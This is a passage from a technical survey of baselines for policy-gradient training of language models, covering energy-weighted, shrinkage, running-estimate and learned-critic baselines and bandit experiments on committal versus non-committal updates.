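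The "optimal" baseline also relies on several approximations. The exact solution contains products between the gradients of different tokens, which take too much computation. Li and colleagues replace them by assuming that gradients within a response point in similar directions, the opposite of OPO's assumption. This cannot hold in general for on-policy data, where those products average zero, although they may not once multiplied by the reward. Even under this assumption, the derivation gives a mixture of the energy-weighted average and the plain group mean. When a tenth of the energy has accumulated, the plain mean should have 90% of the weight. The published method drops the plain mean, partly on the grounds that the weighted part better reflects the differences between responses.

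OTB also includes each response's own reward in the baseline, which shrinks the response's advantage at each position by a factor that depends on its share of the energy there. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias negligible, but it may not be in a group of four responses. The baseline at each position uses only the responses that have not yet ended. Once only one response remains, its baseline equals its own reward, so its advantage is zero and its remaining tokens have no effect on the policy.

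The experiments sampled 16 responses to each mathematics problem and scored them with a checker. Qwen3-8B-Base wrote ordinary solutions, while Qwen2.5-7B could run Python code over up to five turns. The table shows accuracy averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. "Energy-weighted, whole response" means the formula for $b^*$ with total energy as the weight.

| Method | Ordinary solutions | With Python |
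|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.0 | 45.6 |
| RLOO | 54.6 | 45.9 |
| OPO | 60.1 | 48.1 |
| Energy-weighted, whole response | 58.6 | 47.5 |
| SimpleTIR | – | 54.5 |
| OTB | 61.5 | 58.4 |

SimpleTIR, a method for training with tools, discards invalid responses to keep training stable. OTB had the highest peak score on every benchmark. Most of the other runs with Python collapsed after about 100 steps, so the scores in the table largely reflect how long each method trained without collapsing. OTB remained stable with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, with up to ten turns and with a 14-billion-parameter model. With groups of four, it performed about as well as with groups of 32 while generating 66% to 68% fewer tokens in total. At equal response lengths, a group of 32 generates eight times as many tokens per step as a group of four, so the reduction would have been larger if the small groups had not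 needed more steps or longer responses.

Li and colleagues found that longer responses within a group tended to have less total energy, which contradicts OPO's assumption. Yet OPO scored slightly higher on average than the whole-response energy-weighted baseline in both settings. Training collapsed early in separate runs that used length as the weight in either formula.

The evidence on variance is indirect. Li and colleagues measured the gradient's overall length directly, and their plots show sudden surges for the other methods but not for OTB. But they estimated gradient variance from the same logit-based quantity that sets the weights in OTB. A baseline designed to reduce noise according to that quantity will have low estimated variance, whether or not the quantity tracks true gradient lengths.

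### Shrinking toward other prompts

A shrinkage baseline mixes the prompt's leave-one-out mean, which is noisy in small groups, with the steadier mean of the whole batch. The idea goes back to a result by the statisticians Charles Stein and Willard James, who showed that when someone estimates three or more averages at once from normally distributed data, pulling each estimate toward a common value lowers the total squared error. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, applied this to language models with the baseline

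$$b_i=(1-\lambda)\,\bar R_{-i}+\lambda\,\bar R_{\text{other}},$$

where $\bar R_{-i}$ is the leave-one-out mean for the prompt and $\bar R_{\text{other}}$ is the mean reward on the other prompts in the batch. The best mixing weight is approximately

$$\lambda=\frac{v}{v+d},\qquad v=\frac{\text{average reward variance within a prompt}}{G-1},$$

where $d$ is the variance of the true mean rewards across prompts. (The exact formula also multiplies λ by (n−1)/n for a batch of n prompts.) This follows from minimising the baseline's squared error, which is about $(1-\lambda)^2v+\lambda^2d$. More weight goes to the batch when groups are small, which raises $v$, or when prompts are alike, which lowers $d$.

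The table gives λ for two batches in which half of the prompts have one success rate and half another.

| Responses per prompt | Success rates 20% and 60% | Success rates 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

In the first batch with four responses per prompt, the mean reward is 0.4 and λ is 0.625. If a prompt's rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct response has a leave-one-out mean of 0 and a shrinkage baseline of 0.25, so its advantage is 0.75 instead of 1. Each wrong response has a leave-one-out mean of 1/3 and a baseline of 0.375, so its advantage is about −0.38 instead of −0.33. The advantages no longer sum to zero. In a group with no correct response, the baseline is now 0.25 and every response gets −0.25, while in an all-correct group every response gets about +0.38. Shrinkage therefore provides a training signal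 from zero-variance groups, an effect that *EBPO* (2026) emphasises in its own shrinkage version of GRPO. The expected update is still exactly the policy gradient, because neither average contains the response's own reward and Zeng and colleagues estimate λ from the other prompts.

In this example, shrinkage cuts the baseline's squared error by 62.5%, from 0.067 to 0.025. The variance of the advantage falls by only 16%, from 0.267 to 0.225, because most of that variance comes from the randomness of the response's own reward, which no baseline can remove.

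In practice, the program has to estimate $v$ and $d$ from the batch. Zeng and colleagues estimate $d$ from the spread of the observed group averages, which also contains sampling noise, so their λ tends to be too low. In the example it would be about 0.36, which still removes half of the baseline's squared error. In *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025), Yu, Kothawade and colleagues independently developed a similar baseline for image generators, and they subtract this noise. They showed lower gradient errors than RLOO's, but only in simulations.

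To measure gradient variance directly, Zeng and colleagues generated 256 responses to each of 128 mathematics questions with Qwen3-4B-Base and treated the gradient from all of them as the true gradient. They then compared it with gradients from small batches of 64 questions. Shrinkage reduced the error by 12.5% with two responses per question, 8.6% with four and 5.7% with eight. A better baseline does little to reduce the part of this error that comes from using only half of the questions. The baseline's own squared error fell more, by 39.4%, 25.1% and 13.4% compared with RLOO. In another test with four responses per prompt, a λ of 0.4 lowered gradient variance by 14.7% and 11.8% on two kinds of puzzles and by 5.3% on a mixture of both. The best λ was about 0.4 in all three cases, close to what their formula gave for the two kinds of puzzles, so the low estimates of λ seem to do little harm.

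The paper also reports variance reductions of 11.2% to 67.1% during training. The upper end is more than a better baseline alone should achieve, because even using each prompt's exact mean reward as the baseline would reduce the variance of the advantage by only half with two responses and by a quarter with four. The runs being compared had produced different policies by then, which probably explains much of the excess.

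Shrinkage improves scores moderately. With four responses per question, its accuracy was 2.3% to 5.5% higher than RLOO's in relative terms on mathematics benchmarks, and 4.8% to 15.2% higher on logic puzzles. The most careful comparison used a half-billion-parameter model trained on the school mathematics dataset GSM8K, with five random seeds per method. Shrinkage scored highest of six baselines at every group size, but led the runner-up by only 0.4 to 0.9 points. With eight responses per question, individual shrinkage runs differed by more than two points.

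Zeng and colleagues also tested shrinkage on human preferences, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model fitted to 700,000 preference pairs. Compared with RLOO, shrinkage raised the win rate from 55.3% to 56.7% on one set of difficult chat prompts, from 5.6% to 7.4% on a newer set, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing. Pooling rewards across prompts is riskier here than with a checker. People compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model may score all responses to one prompt higher than those to another for no meaningful reason. The formula partly protects against this, because such offsets increase $d$ and reduce the weight on the batch.

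*$V_{0.5}$* (2026) uses the prediction of a general-purpose value model, a kind of critic, as the shrinkage target instead of the batch mean. It also proves a bound on gradient variance in terms of the baseline's squared error.

### Remembering earlier steps: SPO

A prompt usually comes up more than once in training, and its earlier rewards also give some indication of its difficulty. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO; Xu and Ding, 2025) keeps a running estimate of each prompt's success rate and uses it as the baseline, so it needs only one response per prompt at each step.

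For 0/1 rewards, the program stores two numbers for each prompt, roughly a count of recent successes $\alpha$ and a count of recent failures $\beta$. The baseline is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After a response with reward $r$, the program updates the counts to

$$\alpha\leftarrow\rho\,\alpha+r,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\rho\,\beta+(1-r).$$

The factor ρ reduces the weight of old results. It lies between 0.875 and 0.96 and is lower when the policy has changed more since it last answered the prompt. If a prompt has a success count of 2 and a failure count of 6, its baseline is 0.25, and a correct response gets an advantage of 0.75. With ρ = 0.875, the counts then become 2.75 and 5.25, and the next baseline is 0.34. The baseline meets the independence condition because the program calculates the advantage before updating the counts. For graded rewards, a moving average can replace the counts.

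SPO then subtracts the batch mean from the advantages and divides by the batch standard deviation. It also samples prompts with probability proportional to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}+0.05$, where $\hat v$ is the estimated success rate. This favours prompts of medium difficulty, unlike GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a Python tool and rewards from a checker. GRPO used 256 prompts per step with eight responses each, and SPO used 2,048 prompts with one response each. Over five competition benchmarks, the average accuracy of a single response was nearly the same, 56.0% for SPO and 55.7% for GRPO, and GRPO was ahead on AIME 2024 by 77.6% to 74.9%. SPO's advantage was mainly in majority voting among 32 responses, which gave the correct answer on 63.8% of problems, against 60.4% for GRPO.

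The two methods differ in baseline, normalization and choice of prompts, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. In smaller experiments on AIME 2025, removing the running estimate severely reduced accuracy, so some prompt-specific baseline is necessary when each prompt gets one response. Starting the estimates from scratch made early training unstable and the final result worse. Xu and Ding normally initialise them with eight responses to every prompt. When training on 17,000 problems, that would take as many responses as 66 training steps.

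"Single-stream Policy Optimization" (SPO) measured the variance of the advantages, not of the gradients, and found it nearly 50% lower than the variance of the raw rewards. The paper also argues that GRPO's gradient variance is almost twice SPO's on prompts with a success rate of 10%, mainly because many groups of eight responses have zero reward variance. This overstates the effect of those groups. With eight responses, a leave-one-out advantage has only 14% more variance than an advantage computed with a perfectly known mean, and that figure already includes zero-variance groups. If the policy did not change, SPO's running estimate would be about as precise as an average of 15 to 49 responses, compared with seven for leave-one-out. But the policy keeps changing, and the estimate lags behind it.

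SPO may reduce gradient noise more through its larger number of prompts than through its baseline. Sampling one response to each of eight prompts covers more of the training set than sampling eight responses to one prompt, and uses the same amount of compute. Xu and Ding did not test this effect separately.

The method also avoids waiting for the slowest response in a group, which matters when the policy uses tools and some attempts take several times as long as others. In a simulation, collecting 24 responses took 486 seconds with groups and 112 seconds without them. The faster procedure started 48 attempts and kept the first 24 to finish. In real training, keeping the first to finish would favour quick responses. The data would then not be a fair sample from the policy, and the proof that a baseline adds no bias would not apply.

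## A learned critic against the group mean

A critic predicts the expected reward from the prompt and the response so far, so training requires only one response per prompt. SPO's running estimates also work with one response, but they give every token in it the same baseline, whereas a critic makes a new prediction before each token. However, using a critic requires training a second network, and its predictions may be wrong.

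### Bootstrapping and λ

Suppose a policy solves a problem in two steps, first choosing plan A or plan B with equal probability and then carrying it out. Plan A succeeds 90% of the time and plan B 10%, so an accurate critic predicts 0.5 before the choice and 0.9 or 0.1 after it. If a response chooses plan A but fails because of an arithmetic error, a group mean of 0.5 gives both steps an advantage of −0.5, which discourages the good plan as well as the error.

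The simplest way to use a critic is to score each step as the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that step. The slip then gets 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, but plan A still gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Bootstrapping replaces the final reward with the critic's next prediction, so plan A gets 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, whether or not this response succeeds.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO, mixes the two approaches. Write $V_t$ for the prediction before token $t$ and $\delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t$ for the change in the prediction, with the reward $R$ taking the place of the next prediction after the last token. If the reward arrives only at the end and later rewards are not discounted, the advantage is

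$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R-V_t$, so there is no bootstrapping. At λ = 0 the advantage estimate uses only the next change in the prediction.

| Baseline | Advantage of plan A | Advantage of the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Critic, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Critic, λ = 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.9 |
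| Critic, λ = 0 | +0.4 | −0.9 |

Over many responses, plan A's advantage averages +0.4 for every λ. At λ = 1, it is +0.5 nine times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise, and bootstrapping removes this noise.

Setting λ below 1 also makes the update depend on the critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.3 after plan A and 0.7 after plan B, then at λ = 0 plan A always gets an advantage of −0.2 and plan B gets +0.2. Training then pushes the policy toward the worse plan, and drawing more samples does not correct this. At λ = 1, the same critic only adds noise, because each prediction acts as an ordinary baseline that does not depend on the next token. An exact critic adds no bias at any λ.

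Even a λ close to 1 can mean heavy bootstrapping in a long response. With λ = 0.99 and 1,000 tokens, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00004 in the first token's advantage. Many recent methods therefore adapt λ to the response length L, using $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha L)$. This keeps the final reward's weight at the first token near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long response, or about 14% when α is 0.5. Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved training on a set of reasoning tasks. They note that earlier studies often compared 1 only with much smaller values, such as 0.95. This may partly explain why Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO did worse when it relied more on its critic.

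### Alignment and noise scale

Averaging over more responses reduces noise but not bias, so whether a learned critic or the group mean works better can depend on the batch size, the number of responses per update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective but computed advantages differently. At each batch size, PPO sampled one response per prompt, while GRPO sampled a group, usually of 16.

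Wei and colleagues describe each method by two numbers. Alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the gradient estimate, expressed per response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. They focus on direction because the gradient's length has little effect on the updates made by optimizers such as AdamW. By this measure the plain group mean has no bias, since its factor of (G−1)/G changes only the length.

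For a batch of $B$ responses, the average squared length of the estimated gradient is $1+\nu/B$ times that of the method's average gradient. The expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

When B is small, noise dominates and a low ν matters most. As B grows, the cosine approaches c, and more sampling cannot raise c. The table uses invented values to show how one method can overtake another.

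| Batch size | Heavy bootstrapping (c = 0.90, ν = 200) | Light bootstrapping (c = 0.98, ν = 600) | Group mean (c = 1, ν = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,384 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the crossover batch size,

$$B^*=\frac{c_{\text{critic}}^2\,\nu_{\text{group}}-c_{\text{group}}^2\,\nu_{\text{critic}}}{c_{\text{group}}^2-c_{\text{critic}}^2}.$$

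Here the group mean overtakes the heavily bootstrapped critic at about 3,200 responses and the lightly bootstrapped one at about 9,100. If the two alignments are nearly equal, the crossover may require a larger batch than is practical, and the methods converge.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula in simulation on Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, where it controls a running robot. They estimated the true gradient for each tested policy from about two million simulated episodes. The formula's median error was 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO but had a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, PPO's gradient was worse on both measures.

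As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. The batch size at which GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped PPO also rose, from 4 to 65,536 in Pendulum.

### Results with language models

The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-3B with a checker and three random seeds. The terminal runs trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks with shell commands in up to 64 turns, and rewards came from hidden tests. The table shows average test scores in percent. A smaller α means more bootstrapping.

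| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
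| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO clearly beat the most heavily bootstrapped PPO version and tied with the other two PPO versions. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048. The formula predicts this pattern, although Wei and colleagues measured alignment and noise scale only in the control tasks.

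The comparison at the smallest batches somewhat favors PPO. Before the mathematics runs, the critic trained on 3,200 responses from the starting model, as many as the policy generated in an entire run with a batch size of 4. Wei and colleagues also tuned the critic's learning rate but used the same policy learning rate at every batch size.

A critic also takes computing time. On terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 and α = 0.5 scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. Those figures leave out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which several runs shared, but PPO would need less than half of GRPO's total even if all 50 were added to one run. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18% to 29% less compute. The advantage of a critic therefore depends on how much computation the responses take. Generating them took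 about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on terminal tasks, and these estimates do not include the processors that run the shell commands.

The terminal results come from a single training seed. Their error bars cover only repeated evaluation of the same trained model, so they may understate the uncertainty. At a batch size of 512, for example, α = 0.5 beat α = 1.5 by 4.3 points on validation tasks but trailed it by 1.3 points on the test benchmarks. Each language-model setting also used only one starting model and a fixed number of updates. None of the runs used a reward model trained on human preferences.

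An earlier comparison on control tasks found a similar trend. In *Group Policy Gradient*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) replaced PPO's critic with the average return of parallel simulations at the same time step. On a spacecraft-landing task with four simulations, PPO scored 118 and the group method 74. With 128 simulations, the group method scored 257 and PPO 201. Rewards in those tasks can arrive at every step, whereas most language-model training gives a single reward at the end.

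### Showing the critic the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can receive information that the policy will never have, which researchers call privileged information. For instance, a critic given the reference answer to a math problem can detect that a partial solution has already gone wrong.

The independence condition for baselines also applies token by token, so giving the critic privileged information need not bias the update as long as that information is independent of the policy's next token. A reference answer meets this condition because it exists before the response does. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it. Later tokens of the same response, its own reward, and any feedback on it do not. The guarantee applies fully at λ = 1. With bootstrapping, an inaccurate critic can bias the update, whether or not it has privileged information.

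Venkatraman and colleagues tested the privileged critic at λ = 1, so any benefit had to come from lower noise. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and gave the critic the correct answer for a mixture of short reasoning puzzles, the solved grid for Sudoku, and the group's other three responses with their rewards for predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. Training with this critic earned higher rewards than training with an ordinary critic in every comparison, and higher rewards than using the group mean wherever they tested both. The gain over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku, where judging a move without the solution means solving much of the puzzle. The results are training rewards averaged over two or three seeds, and the comparison with the group mean does not account for the computation the critic requires.

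A more accurate critic does not always produce a better policy. In the mathematics experiments by Wei and colleagues, a critic given the answer and a worked solution explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Near the start of a response, the two were almost equally accurate. The resulting policies differed by at most 0.3 points on the test benchmarks. If the choices that decide success come early, a critic that improves mainly toward the end does little to improve the policy.

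Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which mixes the leave-one-out mean with the critic's prediction:

$$b_t=(1-\rho)\,\bar R_{-i}+\rho\,V_t.$$

Training starts with ρ = 0, so the new critic has no influence at first. After each batch, the program estimates which ρ would have predicted the rewards best and moves its running value toward that estimate. It uses the new value only from the next batch on, because otherwise a response's own reward would affect its baseline. TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. It beat the group mean on the reasoning puzzles and formal mathematics, tied with it on program prediction and lost to it on Sudoku.

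### Why critics become unstable

Critics may owe some of their poor reputation to avoidable training mistakes. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for such mistakes by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve some of the time. Any sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a small set. They used λ = 0.99 as a stress test because the critic's errors strongly affect the policy at that value.

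One problem was that the critic could predict impossible values. When rewards are 0 or 1, the expected reward must lie in that range, but an ordinary output layer can produce any number. Qi and colleagues pass the output through a scaled arctangent to keep it within the reward range, which made training stable.

Another problem was the critic's training target. Many programs use a bootstrapped target, which includes the critic's own earlier predictions. The critic soon explained almost all the variance in this target while training remained unstable, because it was largely learning to reproduce its own predictions. Training the critic on the actual final reward solved this. The policy's advantages can still use bootstrapping, which reduces their noise.

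Qi and colleagues also stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. That division can inflate small errors, and Wei and colleagues kept it in their PPO runs, so a better critic recipe might shift their crossovers to larger batches.

The full method, BPCO, adds a length-adaptive λ and a limit on how far each token's probability can move. In larger tests against Dr. GRPO, BPCO sampled one response per prompt and Dr. GRPO sampled 16, with the same total number of responses per step. BPCO did better on a set of about 40,000 math problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also did better with one version of a 30-billion-parameter model and roughly tied with Dr. GRPO on another version. The comparison does not count the critic's computation and memory.

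Giving the critic the reference answer sped up learning on both the small and the large set. Accuracy on new problems improved with the large set, but with the small set it peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting.

In one experiment, a language model scored open-ended responses against a rubric for each prompt. Reward rose faster with BPCO than with the group mean, though the group-mean run eventually reached a comparable level. Including the rubric in the critic's input improved its predictions but not the policy. This is useful evidence outside mathematics, but it comes from a single task and a 4-billion-parameter model.

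### One response per prompt for agents

Like SPO, a method with a critic can train on an agent's attempt as soon as it ends, without waiting for the rest of a group. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) present such a method, SAO, in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They used it in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

SAO pretrains the critic on a lot of data, then updates it twice for every policy update so that its predictions keep up with the changing policy. It freezes the critic's attention layers during reinforcement learning because training them produced very large gradients. When an agent calls a tool, GAE skips the tool's output and connects the agent's last token before the call to its first token after the output.

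The main experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model and 128 responses per batch. GRPO sampled eight responses to each of 16 prompts and used the same rule for importance ratios as SAO. The running mean in the table is the average of the last eight rewards on the same prompt.

| Benchmark | Before training | Running mean | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with Python | 80.4 | 79.8 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
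| BeyondAIME, with Python | 53.3 | 55.3 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, with Python | 75.2 | – | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench, with Python | 53.3 | – | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 23.0 | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

SAO led GRPO by 2.8 to 4.3 points. This agrees with Wei and colleagues, who found that critics help agents at small batch sizes. The smallest batch size they tried on terminal tasks was 128. The running mean barely improved on the starting model. In a separate writing task, the judge's preferred style changed twice during training, and the critic adapted faster than a baseline averaged over recent rewards.

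Much of SAO's success may depend on its pretrained critic, which is not public. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method with a 4-billion-parameter model and only ten warm-up steps of critic pretraining. When policy training began, the critic's predictions were much worse than guessing the average. The table shows the critic's lead over GRPO, in points, averaged over three years of AIME problems.

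| Training step | Mathematics in text | Mathematics with Python |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.9 | −6.0 |
| 500 | −1.7 | +1.4 |

Bai and colleagues suggest that the critic eventually helps more with tools because it can distinguish a good plan from a later mistake, whereas text-only solutions have less of this structure. The evidence for this explanation is weak because the final gaps are small for a test of 90 problems, though the early deficit is much clearer.

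Their remedy, like TETHER, starts from the group. The policy first trains with GRPO advantages in groups of eight, while the critic learns to predict which responses will score above their group's average. Once the critic ranks responses well enough, training switches permanently to one response per prompt. After 500 steps, this method scored 67.0% on text problems and 64.6% with Python, compared with 63.6% and 61.8% for GRPO.

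### One response per prompt without a critic

In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on single responses without a critic. Their baseline is the mean reward of the batch, as in the plain version of REINFORCE++.

A controlled test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared two otherwise identical setups: a batch-mean baseline with one response to each of 128 prompts, and a group-mean baseline with four responses to each of 32 prompts. Over 30 evaluations on AIME problems, the batch mean was ahead by 0.43 points on average, but over the last seven the group mean led by 0.22. Both gaps are smaller than the usual change from one evaluation to the next. The conditions suited the batch mean because the starting model solved every training problem between 20% and 80% of the time. With a wider range of difficulty, a shared baseline would fit individual prompts less well.

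The batch mean also worked only with a loss averaged within each response first, then across responses. Suppose a correct response has 100 tokens and a wrong one 300, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Averaging over all 400 tokens gives the correct response a total weight of +0.125 and the wrong one −0.375, so the update discourages the wrong response more than it encourages the correct one. Averaging within each response first gives them equal and opposite weights. Hu and colleagues continued one tool-use run from the same checkpoint with each method. After about 150 updates, 45.3% of responses hit the length limit with averaging over all tokens, compared with 17.2% with averaging within each response.

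This is the same division by response length that Dr. GRPO removed because it weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers. Both findings can hold if different effects dominate. Responses to one prompt often have similar lengths, so the positive and negative weights within a group nearly balance anyway, but failures across a batch tend to come from harder prompts with longer responses, so the imbalance there can be large.

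FlashREINFORCE's success is hard to reconcile with the running mean's poor result in the SAO experiments, since a running mean at least adapts to the prompt. The models, data and losses all differed, so neither result settles how much a baseline for single responses needs to depend on the prompt. Hu and colleagues compared their method mainly with group baselines and acknowledge that a learned critic could assign credit more precisely across the turns of a long task.

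## Bandit experiments: equal variance, different outcomes

Two baselines can give gradient estimates with the same mean and variance and still lead training to different policies. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed this with bandits, simple reinforcement learning problems in which the policy repeatedly chooses one of a few actions and receives that action's reward. The closest equivalent for a language model would be a single prompt with only two or three possible responses.

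The main example from Chung and colleagues has three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines 0.5 below and 0.5 above the minimum-variance one have the same variance. They ran training 15 times with each. With the lower baseline, some runs ended at a policy that always chose the second-best action, while every run with the higher one reached the best action. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best action. When the baseline was the policy's current expected reward, which a group mean estimates, every run reached the best action but took longer.

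The problem was hard because the starting policy chose the worst action 88% of the time and the best action 0.6% of the time. When all three actions started equally likely, only the lower baseline still failed.

### One update by hand

These runs used the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient so that the size of a step reflects how much the policy's probabilities change, not how much its parameters change. For a policy with one logit per action, sampling action $a$ changes only that action's logit:

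$$\theta_a\leftarrow\theta_a+\eta\,\frac{R_a-b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The policy samples $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, so the average change in its logit is $\eta(R_a-b)$. A different baseline shifts all the average changes by the same amount, which has no effect on the probabilities.

Suppose the policy currently chooses the best action 5% of the time, the second-best 90% and the worst 5%. The minimum-variance baseline for this update is the average reward weighted by $1/\pi(a)$, which is 0.505. The two baselines to compare are 0.5 below and above it, at 0.005 and 1.005. Suppose the step size is 0.025 and the policy samples the second-best action. With the lower baseline, the update adds 0.025 × 0.695/0.9 = 0.019 to that action's logit, and its probability rises from 90% to 90.2%. With the higher baseline, the update subtracts 0.008, and the probability falls to 89.9%.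 The table shows how each possible sample affects the best action.

| Sampled action | Chance | Advantage, lower baseline | Best action's new probability | Advantage, higher baseline | Best action's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.995 | 7.97% | −0.005 | 4.99% |
| Second-best | 90% | +0.695 | 4.91% | −0.305 | 5.04% |
| Worst | 5% | −0.005 | 5.00% | −1.005 | 5.10% |

After an update, the best action's average probability is almost the same in both cases, 5.07% and 5.04%. But with the lower baseline, nine samples in ten reduce that probability, so progress depends on the occasional large increase when the policy samples the best action. Each reduction also makes the next increase less likely. With the higher baseline, nearly every sample raises the best action's probability a little.

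Chung and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour committal, because the policy becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took. If the baseline is below every reward, even the worst action becomes more likely after it is sampled. They call the second kind non-committal, because the policy becomes less likely to repeat the action it just took and stays spread over several actions for longer.

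### Stuck on the worse of two actions

Committal behaviour can become permanent. In another experiment, the policy chose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1, so the advantages were +2 and +1. Chung and colleagues trained the policy 100 times, for 200 steps each time, at each of three step sizes. It ended on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

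Suppose the two actions start equally likely and the step size is 0.5. Three samples of the worse action in a row reduce the better action's probability from 50% to 27%, then 16%, then 9%. After that, it falls by roughly 40% with each further sample of the worse action. The chance of never sampling the better action is about 24%. Chung and colleagues proved that this chance is above zero for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size.

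High variance could also explain this result, because the minimum-variance baseline for two actions removes all the noise and always leads to the better action. To separate the two explanations, Chung and colleagues analysed baselines at a fixed distance from the minimum-variance baseline. If the baseline is more than 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the policy can get stuck on the worse action forever. If it is less than 1 away in either direction, the policy converges to the better action. If it is 1 or more above, the better action's logit eventually exceeds any given level, though it may fall back. Baselines 1.5 below and 1.5 above therefore have equal variance but different guarantees.

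### When the minimum-variance baseline fails

With three actions, even the minimum-variance baseline can fail. If their rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0 and they start out equally likely, the baseline is about 0.57. The second-best action then has an advantage of 0.13, so sampling it makes it more likely. As its probability grows, the baseline falls toward 0.5 and its advantage grows toward 0.2. The policy can therefore keep choosing the second-best action forever, just as it could with the worse of two actions.

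A baseline between 0.7 and 1, which Chung and colleagues call a gap baseline, avoids this. The best action has a positive advantage and the others have negative ones, so every sample makes the best action more likely. Chung and colleagues proved that with a gap baseline the policy converges to the best action with probability 1. At the start of training, a baseline of 0.85 gives almost twice the variance of the minimum-variance baseline.

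The theorem proves that the minimum-variance baseline can fail, so low variance does not guarantee a good outcome. It does not show that such failures are common, and the baseline performed very well in the experiments with a uniform start. Using a gap baseline also requires rough estimates of the values of the best and second-best actions, which are usually unavailable during training when rewards are graded.

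The underlying problem is that the policy collects its own data, so a bad update leads to worse samples and then to more bad updates. Chung and colleagues proved that any bounded baseline works if a separate policy chooses the actions, importance ratios correct for the difference, and no action's sampling probability falls as fast as $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

### The committal rate

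In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) explained why the policy's expected reward, which they call the value baseline, works as a baseline. They proved that with it, the natural policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Lower variance cannot explain this, because the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without the baseline.

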